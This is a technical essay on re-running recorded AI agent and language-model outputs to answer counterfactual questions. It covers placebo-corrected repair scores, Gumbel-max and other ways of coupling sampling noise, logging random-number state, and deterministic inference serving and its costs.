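The re-runs share 16 sets of draws, but those draws are new, so the comparison estimates the average effect of an action from that moment. A counterfactual about a recorded fire would require that fire's own draws.

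### Subtracting a second chance

A repaired run may succeed simply because the agent had another try. Canale and Soulis correct for this in ReplayRCA. A model reads a failed run from their simulated online shop, picks a step and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the shop to its state before that step, executes the replacement, and lets the original agent continue five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

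The placebo matters because 27.7% of runs succeeded without any repair when Canale and Soulis restarted them at a random step with the original action. These restarts scored −0.6 points, close to the expected zero. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored +51.3 points on 62 failures, with a 95% interval from +40 to +63. No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

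In one failed run, the agent issued refunds for late deliveries and then sent the customer an incomplete email. Seven models each proposed a better email, and all five continuations from each new email succeeded. With the original email, one of five succeeded, so these repairs scored +80. Another model changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. None of the continuations from that change succeeded, while three of five succeeded with the original refund, so it scored −60.

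These success rates are averages over fresh noise, but we can still learn quite a lot from them about the original run. After Grok 4.7's repairs, 55.8% of continuations succeeded, which implies that about 4.5% succeeded with the placebo. For a failure with exactly these two rates, Tian and Pearl's bounds give a probability between 54% and 58% that the repair would have rescued the original run, given that it failed. The range is narrow because the original action almost always fails, so the failure tells us little about the noise in that run.

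Canale and Soulis made this situation more likely by keeping only failures where the agent recovered in at most 20% of restarts from its first irreversible action. The average recovery rate was 3.5%. For an agent that fails half the time, the same calculation could leave the answer very uncertain. Five continuations also give only a rough estimate of the success rate for any one failure.

A repair can work without correcting the original mistake. For example, if an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, Canale and Soulis accept a repair at either step.

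### Rates of behaviour and single responses

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies the causes of unexpected answers by editing prompts. Its system, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each prompt and looks for surprising behaviour. An AI investigator then makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, collects new responses to each version, and compares how often the behaviour occurs. The model and its settings stay the same, but the sampling noise is new each time.

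In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named max and min. In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. After the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, it made this mistake in 1 of 30 responses.

If we treat the measured average rates as exact, Tian and Pearl's bounds imply that renaming the parameters would have prevented at least 96% (25/26) of the original mistakes. We can therefore be fairly confident that the names caused any particular mistake, even without knowing the sampling noise for that response.

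Smaller changes in the rate reveal much less about a single response. CHIVE counts an edit as changing the behaviour if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moves by at most 15. Suppose an edit lowers the rate of a mistake from 60% to 45%. CHIVE would count this as no change, but for a response that contained the mistake, the probability that the edit would have prevented it could be anywhere from 25% to 92%. The thresholds are reasonable for sorting claims about rates, but a small change in the rate does not show that the edit would have made no difference to a given response.

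Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether another model could predict these results without running the edited prompts. They gave it the transcript, a proposed edit, and one of three tools that read the internal activity of the model under study. None of the tools improved its predictions compared with reading the transcript alone. In a summary of the work, they advise treating causal claims based on such tools as suggestive evidence only, and testing them by experiment where possible.

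### Re-running with the original luck

All these experiments assume that the re-run starts from the right state. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which re-runs agents that write software, tested the effect of a wrong state by replacing some of the recorded tool outputs with outputs from other re-runs. Agents trained on the results got gradually worse, and using two re-runs instead of one recovered 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. But if imperfect replay shifts the results in one direction, averaging more re-runs will not generally remove the error. For example, if a price list has changed since the original run, every re-run will use the wrong prices.

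Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, re-ran language-model agents that answer questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Their method, TWICE, changes one turn, such as a search query, and reuses the original random draws in all later turns. They call the re-run the episode's twin. The search engine and the grader always give the same output for the same input, so the outcome depends only on the agent's decisions and its sampling noise.

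Twins were compared with ordinary fresh-noise branches on 1,036 decisions. The reference was the average effect of each decision, estimated from 128 re-runs. Among decisions with more than a negligible effect, fresh-noise branches got the sign wrong 21.7% of the time, which made a helpful decision look harmful or the reverse. Twins got it wrong 6.9% of the time. In the training pairs, the twin had the same outcome as the original episode in 71% of cases, compared with 48% for fresh-noise branches.

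The reference in this comparison is an average over fresh noise, so the test shows that twins estimate average effects efficiently but does not check their answers about individual episodes. Those answers follow from the design, provided that the search engine is deterministic and that reusing the draws keeps the agent's luck the same.

Surio and colleagues prove that the two kinds of branch give the same effect on average and differ only in variance, which was 57% lower for twins. This is compatible with Mahale's view that the choice of noise is more than a question of variance, as the four-step chain shows. The fresh-noise effect of step 0 is 0.5 − y*, and since y* averages 0.5 over many runs, the effect averages 0. The same-noise effect is 0 in every run. Someone who trains an agent on thousands of episodes will therefore get the same average either way, but sooner with the same noise.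 An investigator with one recorded run gets −0.50 with fresh noise and 0 with the same noise, and more fresh re-runs won't bring the two figures closer.

Reusing the random draws worked best for decisions that had little effect on the outcome. The correlation between the outcomes of an episode and its twin was 0.72 for decisions with almost no average effect and 0.21 for those with the largest effects. The correlation was lower for the latter because a decision with a large effect changes what the agent reads afterwards, and the same draws can then produce different words.

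## What "the same randomness" means after the change

After a decision is changed, the model computes new probabilities for each word, so the same random draws can produce different words. A re-run with the same randomness therefore needs a rule for matching each old draw to a word under the new probabilities. Several rules fit the model's behaviour equally well but give different counterfactuals.

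### Three ways to draw a token

Language models write in tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes the process as a loop. A neural network takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampler then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The loop repeats until the sampler draws a token that marks the end of the text.

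Each token can be written as a structural equation, T = f(D, U), where D is the network's list of probabilities and U is the sampler's noise. The network computes D, but whoever writes the sampler chooses f, and many different functions produce tokens with exactly the probabilities in D.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens. Their probabilities were (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) in the original run and are (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) after the change.

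Inverse transform sampling draws a number u between 0 and 1 and selects the token whose range of cumulative probability contains u. In the original run, token 1 covers the numbers from 0 to 0.5, token 2 those from 0.5 to 0.8, and token 3 the rest. After the change, the boundaries are at 0.3 and 0.6. If u is 0.55, both runs select token 2. If u is 0.7, the original run selects token 2 and the changed run selects token 3.

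Gumbel-max gives every token its own noise. It draws a number uᵢ between 0 and 1 for each token and picks the token with the largest value of

ln pᵢ + gᵢ, where gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ)

The noise gᵢ follows a Gumbel distribution, which gives the method its name. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (Daliri, Musco and Suresh, 2024) uses an equivalent rule, which picks the token with the smallest value of −ln(uᵢ)/pᵢ. This value is like a finishing time in a race, where likely tokens tend to finish sooner. With u = (0.20, 0.70, 0.75), the original times are about 3.2, 1.2 and 1.4, so the rule picks token 2. With the same u and the new probabilities, the times are about 5.4, 1.2 and 0.7, so it picks token 3.

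A coupling is a rule that links the draws of two runs, and a maximal coupling makes those draws agree as often as possible. If the token drawn in the original run had probability p and now has probability q, the rule keeps it with probability q/p, or always if q is at least p. If the rule doesn't keep the token, it picks a replacement from the tokens whose probability rose, each in proportion to its rise.

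| | Inverse transform | Gumbel-max | Maximal coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the two runs agree | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Chance of drawing token 1 again | 3/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| Chance of drawing token 2 again | 1/3 | 5/6 | 1 |
| Chance of drawing token 3 again | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For inverse transform sampling, the probability of agreement is the total length over which each token's old and new intervals overlap: 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2. For maximal coupling, it is the sum of each token's smaller probability: 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2. Daliri and colleagues derive the formula for Gumbel-max:

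P(agree) = Σⱼ 1 / Σᵢ max(pᵢ/pⱼ, qᵢ/qⱼ)

Here it gives 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.75. Token 2 accounts for 0.25 of this, and 0.25/0.3 = 5/6.

All three procedures give every token its correct probability in both runs, so data from separate runs cannot distinguish them, just as it could not distinguish the two models of a random seed. The counterfactual answer can even depend on the order of the vocabulary. If inverse transform sampling lists token 2 first, token 2 covers the numbers from 0 to 0.3 in both runs, so a sampler that drew token 2 in the first run always draws it again.

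### The case for Gumbel-max

In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) faced this problem in medicine. They wanted to know whether a patient who died would have lived under a different treatment policy. Their model gave the probability of each change in a patient's condition, but not how randomness determined which change occurred.

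They show that inverse transform sampling can give a strange answer. Suppose four outcomes have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second one occurs. Under another treatment, the probabilities would have been 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If the outcomes are listed in numerical order, the counterfactual is certain to be the third outcome, even though the treatment makes the third less likely and leaves the second as likely as before. If the fourth outcome is listed before the third, the counterfactual is the fourth.

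To exclude such answers, Oberst and Sontag propose a condition they call counterfactual stability. If the original outcome was i, the counterfactual outcome cannot be j unless j's probability grew by a larger factor than i's:

qⱼ/pⱼ > qᵢ/pᵢ

Gumbel-max always meets this condition. In the race, changing a token's probability from pᵢ to qᵢ multiplies its finishing time by pᵢ/qᵢ. A token that lost the original race can win the new one only if its multiplier is smaller than the original winner's.

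The condition matters for an agent's choices too. In the earlier example from GRAFT-ATHENA, forcing a new equation type excluded two of four flow formulas, which raised the probability of LLF from 0.2 to 2/3 and that of HLLE from 0.1 to 1/3. Suppose the agent originally drew LLF by inverse transform sampling, with the two excluded formulas first in the list. LLF then covered the random numbers from 0.7 to 0.9. After the change, HLLE covers everything above 2/3, so the agent switches to HLLE only because of the order of the list. With Gumbel-max, LLF had already scored higher than HLLE, and removing the other two formulas doesn't change that, so the agent still chooses LLF.

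Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, add a second argument for Gumbel-max. It concerns samplers that give each token a fixed score, add independent noise from the same distribution to every score, and pick the largest total. Psychologists have used this model of choice since the 1920s. If there are more than two tokens and the network computes the fixed scores, only Gumbel noise produces the right probabilities. The argument rules out alternatives to Gumbel-max only among these samplers, and Ravfogel and colleagues present it mainly as an appeal to precedent.

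Maximal coupling is also stable, because it only switches from a token whose probability fell to one whose probability rose, so stability alone is not enough to identify Gumbel-max. In the three-token example, the data alone allow any probability from 0 to 1 that the sampler draws token 2 again. Stability narrows this range to between 1/3 and 1, and all three procedures give probabilities within it.

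*Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent State Models* (2022) points out that a stable mechanism can also contradict what experts know, for example by allowing a treatment to make a patient worse when doctors know that it never does. Suppose an old version of a solver crashes in 20% of cases, gives a rough answer in 60% and an accurate one in 20%. A new version has rates of 10%, 20% and 70%, and its developers know that it never does worse than the old one on the same case. Stability still allows a case with a rough answer to become a crash, because the probability of a rough answer fell by two thirds and that of a crash by only half. The paper recommends computing the range of answers to the counterfactual question over all acceptable mechanisms, with such knowledge as an added constraint.

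Oberst and Sontag tested their method on 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis. They learned a treatment policy from the patients' records but left out blood glucose and diabetes. Standard evaluation methods wrongly rated this policy above the one that had produced the records, and the counterfactual estimate was similarly optimistic. But the counterfactuals also picked out the 10% of patients who had died and who, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. In one of these cases, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The counterfactuals helped identify which cases to review, but Gumbel-max could not correct the errors in the model of the patients.

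### When only the text survives

If the sampler uses Gumbel-max and the log allows someone to regenerate its noise, the analyst can put the same noise into the changed run. If the log contains only the text, the analyst has to infer the noise. Ravfogel and colleagues do this with a method they call hindsight Gumbel sampling. In terms of the race, it works as follows for each token of the original text:

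1. Draw the winner's finishing time from an exponential distribution with mean 1.
2. Give every other token i that time plus an extra delay, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1/pᵢ. This ensures that the token in the log wins.
3. Multiply each time by pᵢ/qᵢ and see which token wins under the new probabilities.

If the counterfactual text is longer than the original, the method draws fresh noise for the extra tokens.

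In the three-token example, suppose the log shows token 2. Let W be its finishing time and V the extra delay of token 3, which has a mean of 5. The change leaves token 2's time at W and halves token 3's time to (W + V)/2, so token 3 wins only if V is smaller than W. This has probability 0.2/(0.2 + 1) = 1/6. Token 2 wins the other 5/6 of the time, as in the table.

Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to look for side effects of editing a model. One edit to GPT2-XL was supposed to change only the location it gives for the Louvre, from Paris to Rome. They had the original model continue 500 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, inferred the noise, and generated each continuation again with the edited model and the same noise. The normalised edit distance between the two versions was 10–15%, so the edit also affected text unrelated to the Louvre. In sentences about the museum, it changed details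 other than the location. For example, a founding date and founder changed from "in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre" to 1108 and Pope Hadrian.

They generated the original continuations with ordinary sampling and then inferred Gumbel noise for them. A Gumbel-max sampler might have used that noise to produce the same text, but the sampler they actually used may have worked differently. Inferring the noise also requires the original probabilities, so someone must be able to run the same model on the same text.

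*Gumbel Machine* (2026) generates variations on student writing and uses recovered noise to control how similar each new text is to a reference. This is useful for producing related texts, but a counterfactual about a recorded run has to keep all of that run's noise.

### How closely the runs stay together

Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write a story about a Captain Lyra who finds treasure on an island and loses everything she loves. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With fresh noise, the story diverged after a few words. With the original Gumbel noise, it stayed the same for more than a sentence, but then Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of the captain's ship changed only the last few words.

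In a larger test, they changed one token at a time in answers to 2,000 questions and compared the text after the change with the original. For both models, text generated with the original noise was consistently closer to the original than text generated with fresh noise. With Llama 3, inverse transform sampling also kept the texts closer than fresh noise did, but less so than Gumbel-max. Many systems let the sampler choose only among the most likely tokens, which removes the guarantee of stability, although the texts still stayed closer in the tests.

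Mahale measured how often single tokens matched under the old and new probabilities, using artificial probabilities over a 32-token vocabulary. The total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities was about 0.18, slightly less than the 0.2 in the three-token example. Maximal coupling chose the same token 82% of the time, and inverse transform sampling did so 41% of the time. Inverse transform sampling matches less often because a change in one token's probability moves the boundaries of every token after it.

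The size of the gap depends on the setting. Mahale found that, at the same distance, agreement under inverse transform sampling ranged from 63% with 32 tokens to 0.44% with 100,000. Altering the probabilities in a different way raised the 41% to 60%. Sorting the vocabulary by probability lowered agreement to 8.6% in one test but raised it from 63% to 77% in another, and Mahale withdrew an earlier claim that sorting always lowers agreement. Only the figure for maximal coupling is general, because it always equals 1 minus the distance. Mahale did not test any of this on a language model.

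Daliri and colleagues prove that when the distance between two distributions is d, Gumbel-max picks the same token from both with probability at least (1 − d)/(1 + d). For d = 0.18, this bound is 69%, whatever the size of the vocabulary. In their tests on probabilities from real language models, agreement was often close to the maximum possible. They wanted to speed up a large model by having a small one predict its next tokens, which works better when the two agree more often.

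Even if two runs agree on most tokens, they are likely to differ before long. If 0.18 of the probability moved to different tokens at every position, ten tokens in a row would all agree only about 14% of the time under maximal coupling (0.82¹⁰). After the first difference, the two runs continue from different text, so their probabilities may differ more.

### Staying close or replaying the real sampler

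Maximal coupling, which Mahale recommends because it keeps the two runs as close as possible, cannot in general describe what a deployed sampler would have done. An agent's sampler uses only the probabilities of its own run, while maximal coupling also depends on those of the other run. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021) proves that no fixed rule for turning probabilities and noise into a token can produce a maximal coupling for every pair of distributions, even with only three tokens.

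In the three-token example, suppose the agent used inverse transform sampling and logged u = 0.7, which gave token 2. After the change, 0.7 falls in token 3's interval, so it would have drawn token 3. Maximal coupling gives token 2 with certainty, which is wrong for this run.

An investigator who wants to know what this agent would have written should therefore replay the agent's own sampler with the original draws, even if the two texts diverge quickly. Mahale's same-noise effect also reuses the original draws, so an estimate based on maximal coupling may differ from it in a single run.

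All three procedures are valid for estimating an average effect over many runs, though one with more agreement will usually need fewer re-runs. Maximal coupling also gives the minimum share of runs in which a token has to change. In the example, the new probabilities force a different token in 20% of runs, and any further changes depend on the sampler.

The choice of coupling matters when a study counts individual cases. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 generate census records, then changed each person's sex and regenerated the records with the original noise. Income stayed the same or fell for most of the men, and stayed the same or rose for most of the women. The median incomes of the original men and women were equal, so comparing medians would have missed this pattern. But the number of people whose income stayed the same depends on the coupling. In the three-token example, the couplings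 leave 60%, 75% or 80% of cases unchanged.

Analysts outside the company that runs a model may not know how its sampler works. They can then use Gumbel-max as a convention and say so, or report the range over all acceptable mechanisms. In the example, an analyst who assumes only stability would report a probability between 1/3 and 1 that the agent would have drawn token 2 again.

Developers can avoid most of the conflict by using Gumbel-max from the start. It produces the same probabilities as other samplers, and Chatzi and colleagues found that supporting counterfactuals this way adds almost no overhead. Farzaneh and colleagues built their network-control agent with Gumbel-max, so when they reused its token noise, they replayed the mechanism that had run originally.

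### The same words with a different meaning

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) objects that reusing token noise can preserve an agent's words but change what they mean. For example, an agent in a text adventure meets a bear in the woods. It can face the bear (option 1), hide (option 2) or run away (option 3), and it answers "2". Suppose it had instead met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 means facing the lion and the other two are cautious. Reusing the token noise can produce "2" again, so that an agent that hid from the bear now faces the lion.

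The answer "2" is evidence that the noise favoured the token "2". Reusing that noise makes "2" more likely in the jungle as well, so the agent that hid from the bear becomes more likely to confront the lion. Pona and colleagues think a sensible counterfactual should make caution more likely instead.

Their method adds a variable for the meaning of an action, such as whether it is cautious or courageous, and then applies Pearl's steps to that variable:

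1. Infer the noise behind the observed meaning. In this case, the agent was cautious.
2. Use that noise to compute how likely each meaning is in the new situation.
3. Convert these probabilities back into probabilities for the available actions.

Suppose the agent would ordinarily choose options 1, 2 and 3 in the jungle with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and that options 1 and 3 are cautious. The second step raises the probability of a cautious action from 0.5 to 0.9. The third step divides the 0.9 between options 1 and 3 in their original ratio of 3 to 2. The new probabilities are 0.54 for option 1, 0.10 for option 2 and 0.36 for option 3.

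Pona and colleagues compared this method with the reuse of token noise in two writing tasks. In the first, GPT2-XL completed 250 short biographies, and an edit to its internal activity shifted them from typically male to typically female. In the second, two models continued Reddit comments after a change to the last token of the prompt. The table shows how often the counterfactual's most likely meaning differed from the original's, using categories the researchers defined in advance.

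| Task | Meaning | Abstract method | Token noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT2-XL | profession | 4% | 40% |
| Comments, GPT2-XL | emotion | 2% | 32% |
| Comments, Llama-3.2-1B | emotion | 5% | 37% |

When another language model discovered the categories by itself, the abstract method still changed the meaning less often, but the gap was smaller. For the comments, the rates were 27% versus 54% with GPT2-XL, and 41% versus 67% with Llama.

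These results show that the method preserves the chosen meaning, as designed, but not that the agent would have kept it. If editing how a model treats gender also changes the professions it writes about, someone investigating bias needs to see that change, and a method that holds the profession steady will hide most of it.

The two approaches answer different questions. Reusing the sampler's noise gives a correct description of what this program would have done. That noise has no component for caution. If it happened to favour the token "2", the program would have been more likely to answer "2" in the jungle, however odd that looks. The abstract method suits a language model that stands in for a person or an organisation in a simulation, where the cause of a cautious choice may well carry over to a new situation. It still needs an assumption about how noise produces caution, so a mechanism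 must still be chosen, for meanings instead of tokens.

Part of the problem comes from numbering the options. In one of the text games Pona and colleagues studied, the new scene had more options than the original, so they had to fill in a zero for the extra option, which had no noise to reuse. An agent that chooses among named actions can attach the noise to each name. "Hide" then keeps its noise wherever it appears in the list, although the agent still needs fresh noise for an action that was not available before.

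### One seed in two solvers

The programs an agent runs may use random numbers too. A generator computes a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting value, called a seed, and a program takes the next number whenever it needs one. Two programs with the same seed therefore get the same sequence but may use the numbers for different things.

Suppose solver A trains a neural network with 1,000 initial weights. It sets the weights with the first 1,000 numbers from a random number generator and uses the next ones to shuffle the training data. Solver B has a larger network and uses 2,000 numbers for its weights. With the same seed, A starts shuffling with the 1,001st number and B with the 2,001st, so they train on the data in different orders. The first 1,000 weights come from the same numbers, but those numbers may be used in different layers of the network.

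Language models have a similar problem. Suppose an analyst changes the tenth token of a text, restarts the random number generator with the original seed and lets the model continue. The eleventh token then gets the noise originally used for the first. Chatzi and colleagues note that reusing the seed is therefore not enough, and their method instead matches the noise to each token's position.

Running B with A's seed shows exactly what would have happened if the settings had specified solver B and kept the seed. But the result is weak evidence about whether A was unlucky. Suppose B succeeds with 60% of seeds, including this one. B's success may just be luck, and a trivial edit that makes B draw one extra random number at the start could turn it into a failure.

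A better design gives each purpose its own stream of random numbers, for example one for the initial weights and another for the data order. B can then use more numbers for its weights without affecting the data order. Mahale proposes a related rule for agents, under which each draw depends only on the run, the step and the repetition number. One step can then use more draws without shifting those of the next. But if the changed run contains an extra step, the later step numbers no longer match, so step 12 may be a search in one run and a calculation in the other.

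Separate random streams can't match a draw in one solver that has no counterpart in the other. Half of B's weights have no counterpart in A, and the other half may play different roles in B's larger network. A solver without a neural network has no initial weights. The analyst should therefore keep the draws that serve the same purpose in both solvers, run B many times with new random values for the others, and report how often B succeeds.

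## Recording random draws and the computing stack

To reuse a run's random draws, an analyst has to recover them from the log. Few programs store every draw. Most save only the seed, which is enough to repeat a whole run from the start, but a counterfactual question usually concerns a decision partway through.

### The position in the random stream

The log must record the random number generator's position at the decision as well as its seed. If an analyst restores the agent's files and messages as they were at the decision but restarts the generator with the original seed, the run draws the first number in the sequence instead of the next unused one, and every later draw is wrong too.

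Pakhomov and Nijkamp measured how often this changes a run. They used AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent fills hidden slots in a grid by calling tools, and made the tool calls fail at random at a rate of 0.05 or 0.20. They replaced the language model with a fixed program that knew the correct answers and retried any failed call, so differences between two runs could not come from a model.

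They saved snapshots of 24 states and confirmed that each restored copy had the same digital fingerprint as its snapshot. They then continued the live run and the restored copies with the same seed and compared which calls succeeded and which failed. The table gives the number of states, out of 24, in which the two sides of each comparison differed.

| Comparison | Failure rate 0.05 | Failure rate 0.20 |
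|---|---|---|
| Two complete runs with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a state rebuilt by repeating all earlier steps | 0 | 0 |
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and restored copies | 9 | 20 |
| Live run and restored copies, with the stream position saved | 0 | 0 |

The five copies agreed with one another because they all started at the same point in the random-number stream, but the live run was already further along. Restored copies differed from the live run in 38% and 83% of states. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would have expected about 45% and 84% if the draws were completely unrelated, so having the right seed hardly helped.

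The seed also made the problem harder to notice, because the five copies agreed perfectly even though they were wrong. In an earlier version of the experiment without seeds, the copies disagreed in 17 and 22 of the 24 states, which would have alerted anyone who compared them.

The problem did not show up in the final scores, which were the same in every comparison because the program kept retrying until its calls succeeded. A language model might instead respond to an error message by trying another tool or giving up. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure how often that would happen.

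A counterfactual run may differ from the original because different tool calls failed, and the analyst may wrongly attribute the difference to the changed decision. Restoring the snapshot twice and changing the decision in only one copy gives a fair comparison between the two decisions, but both copies then run under tool failures that may not have occurred in the original run.

Saving the position may not be enough if several tasks share one random stream. AgentCE-Bench's software runs parallel tasks on a shared stream, so the numbers each task receives depend on how quickly the others draw theirs.

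### Draws that depend on a key

Mahale's rule determines each draw from a key made up of the run, the step and the repetition number, so it doesn't need positions. A hash function can turn each key into a number that looks random but is always the same for that key. Keeping the repetition number reproduces the original draws, and changing it gives new ones.

Suppose a run has three steps, and a payment or email call fails if the random number drawn for it is below 0.2. In the changed run, the search step draws a second number to break a tie between two results.

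| Step | Original run | Changed run, shared stream | Changed run, keyed draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.31 | 0.31, 0.82 | 0.31, 0.64 |
| Payment | 0.82 | 0.07 (fails) | 0.82 |
| Email | 0.07 (fails) | 0.55 | 0.07 (fails) |

With a shared stream, the extra draw makes the payment fail and the email succeed, although neither has anything to do with the tie. Both calls get their original numbers if draws are keyed, and the search step gets its second number from its own small generator, seeded with the step's key. Each call still computes the same number from its own key if the email call runs before the payment call or both run in parallel.

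The key must not include the agent's message history, because changing one decision would then change the keys of all later steps, and a re-run meant to reuse the same noise would draw fresh noise without warning. Mahale points out that keyed draws add no overhead if developers include them in the original design, but nobody can add them to a run afterwards.

### Why the same prompt can give different text

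A recorded draw determines a token only if the model computes the same probabilities again. If the probabilities differ, the same prompt can produce different text even at a temperature of zero, where the sampler makes no random draws and always picks the most probable token.

Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical outputs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports an experiment in which the open-weight model Qwen3-235B received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and the other eight with "New York City".

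The variation arises because a computer rounds the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 each time, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010, because 1008 rounds to 1010.

A server processes requests from many users together in a batch. The order in which its software adds numbers depends partly on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. Other people's requests are therefore part of the run's exogenous state, but the agent's log contains nothing about them.

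Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, and the results were identical to the last bit. This is evidence against the common explanation that the differences come from the unpredictable timing of parallel processors. When the lab switched to "batch-invariant" code, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses about Feynman were the same.

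At higher temperatures, a small change in the probabilities alters which token is chosen only if the recorded draw is very close to the boundary between two tokens. This is rare for any one token, but a long response contains thousands of tokens, and everything after the first difference may change.

### What deterministic serving costs

With the first batch-invariant code, Thinking Machines Lab needed 42 seconds to generate 1,000 short responses, compared with 26 seconds with the default settings. Two open-source programs for serving language models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer deterministic modes. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, its mode is still in beta and works on recent NVIDIA processors and some from AMD and Intel. SGLang also lets each request have its own sampling seed.

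Estimates of the cost in 2026 vary widely:

- Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, found that batch-invariant code reduced the number of tokens a server could produce per second by up to 74%.
- *LLM-42* (2026) reports a drop of 56% when one deterministic request joined ten ordinary ones, because the whole batch then had to use the slower code.
- *EigenAI* (2026) reports that responses took only about 1.8% longer on a system with fixed hardware and software.

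These figures come from different models, hardware and workloads, so they do not establish a typical overhead. The overhead also depends on the method. Zhao and colleagues keep the ordinary fast code but pad every batch to the same size while the model generates text, and process each prompt separately. In one test, generating the next token for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with batch-invariant code and 32.6 with their system. They also attach the random state to each request rather than its place in the batch, for the same reason that Mahale uses keys.

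An investigator re-running a single case can tolerate the slower responses of deterministic mode. But the original run must also have used that mode, or its results will have depended on unrecorded batch sizes. A company that wants exact re-runs therefore has to use deterministic serving, and accept slower responses, on every run it might later need to investigate.

Re-running from a log may also change the order in which the server adds numbers, even though the text is the same. The model generated its earlier responses one token at a time in the original run, but in the re-run it takes them from the log as input and processes many tokens at once.

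Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Vosti* by having each system generate a response, giving the same text back as input, and comparing the model's raw next-token scores at 384 positions. FlashAttention 3 and Triton are two versions of the code for one part of the model. The table shows how many positions matched to the last bit.

| Serving mode | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
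| vLLM, default | 53 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | 384 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 384 | 192 |
| SGLang, default | 59 | 5 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 384 | 5 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 3 | 3 |
| Vosti | 384 | 384 |

The deterministic modes worked well for Llama in most cases but not for Gemma 3, which is not on vLLM's list of tested models. A mismatch in the scores often leaves the chosen token unchanged, so the text would differ less often than the scores. Still, the results show that a setting labelled "deterministic" doesn't guarantee an exact re-run with every model.

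Qin and colleagues built Vosti to provide a stronger guarantee. They proved that batching and reusing stored results cannot change a response, assuming that the compiler and the processor work correctly. Vosti also passed all 5,488 of their comparisons across seven models. It generates text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode.

Vosti's guarantee applies to one GPU and one fixed configuration, and a different processor, compiler or number format may give different results. Mahale therefore asks for a record of the model version, the number format of its weights, the software versions, the type of processor, and whether the server was batch-invariant.

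The outputs of a small local model are often easier to reproduce. Shah found that a local model handling one request at a time replays exactly with a fixed seed, because the batch size never changes.

### What users of hosted models can record

Many agents use models on another company's servers. Their users can't choose the serving software, and they can record only what the company returns.

**Seeds.** OpenAI introduced a seed setting in November 2023. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) says the setting gives "(mostly) consistent outputs" and describes a system fingerprint that changes when the company changes its servers. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, warns that responses can vary even when the seed and fingerprint are the same. In a forum thread, *Support for seed Parameter in the Responses API*, a user reports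 that OpenAI's newer Responses API does not accept a seed. Another thread, *Seed parameter use in 4.1 (and reasoning models too?)*, says the older Chat Completions interface still does.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated identical requests to a hosted model with the same seed at a temperature of 1, and none of the four responses they could compare matched the original. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. The hosted responses contained no system fingerprint, so the service may have ignored the seed.

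**Model versions.** Some OpenAI model names include a date, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, and others don't, such as gpt-6-astra. An undated name may not be enough to identify the exact version later. Companies also retire models, and users cannot re-run a retired model's decisions however good their logs are. For example, OpenAI announced that it would shut down gpt-5.3-chat-latest on August 10, 2026.

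**Routing.** The model that answers may not be the one the user requested. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that safety classifiers can decline a request to some Claude models, and that developers can have another Claude model answer instead. The response names the model that answered, and a marker shows where the second model took over. For about an hour afterwards, the service may send requests in the same conversation straight to the second model. Those responses still name the model but have no marker, so the log should record the model named in every response. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK AI Security Institute, does this automatically, according to the institute's *Fallbacks*.

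This routing can also change in a re-run. The service identifies the conversation by a fingerprint of its earlier content, so an edit to an earlier message may send the next request back to the first model. If the changed decision came after the switch, the analyst should request the second model directly.

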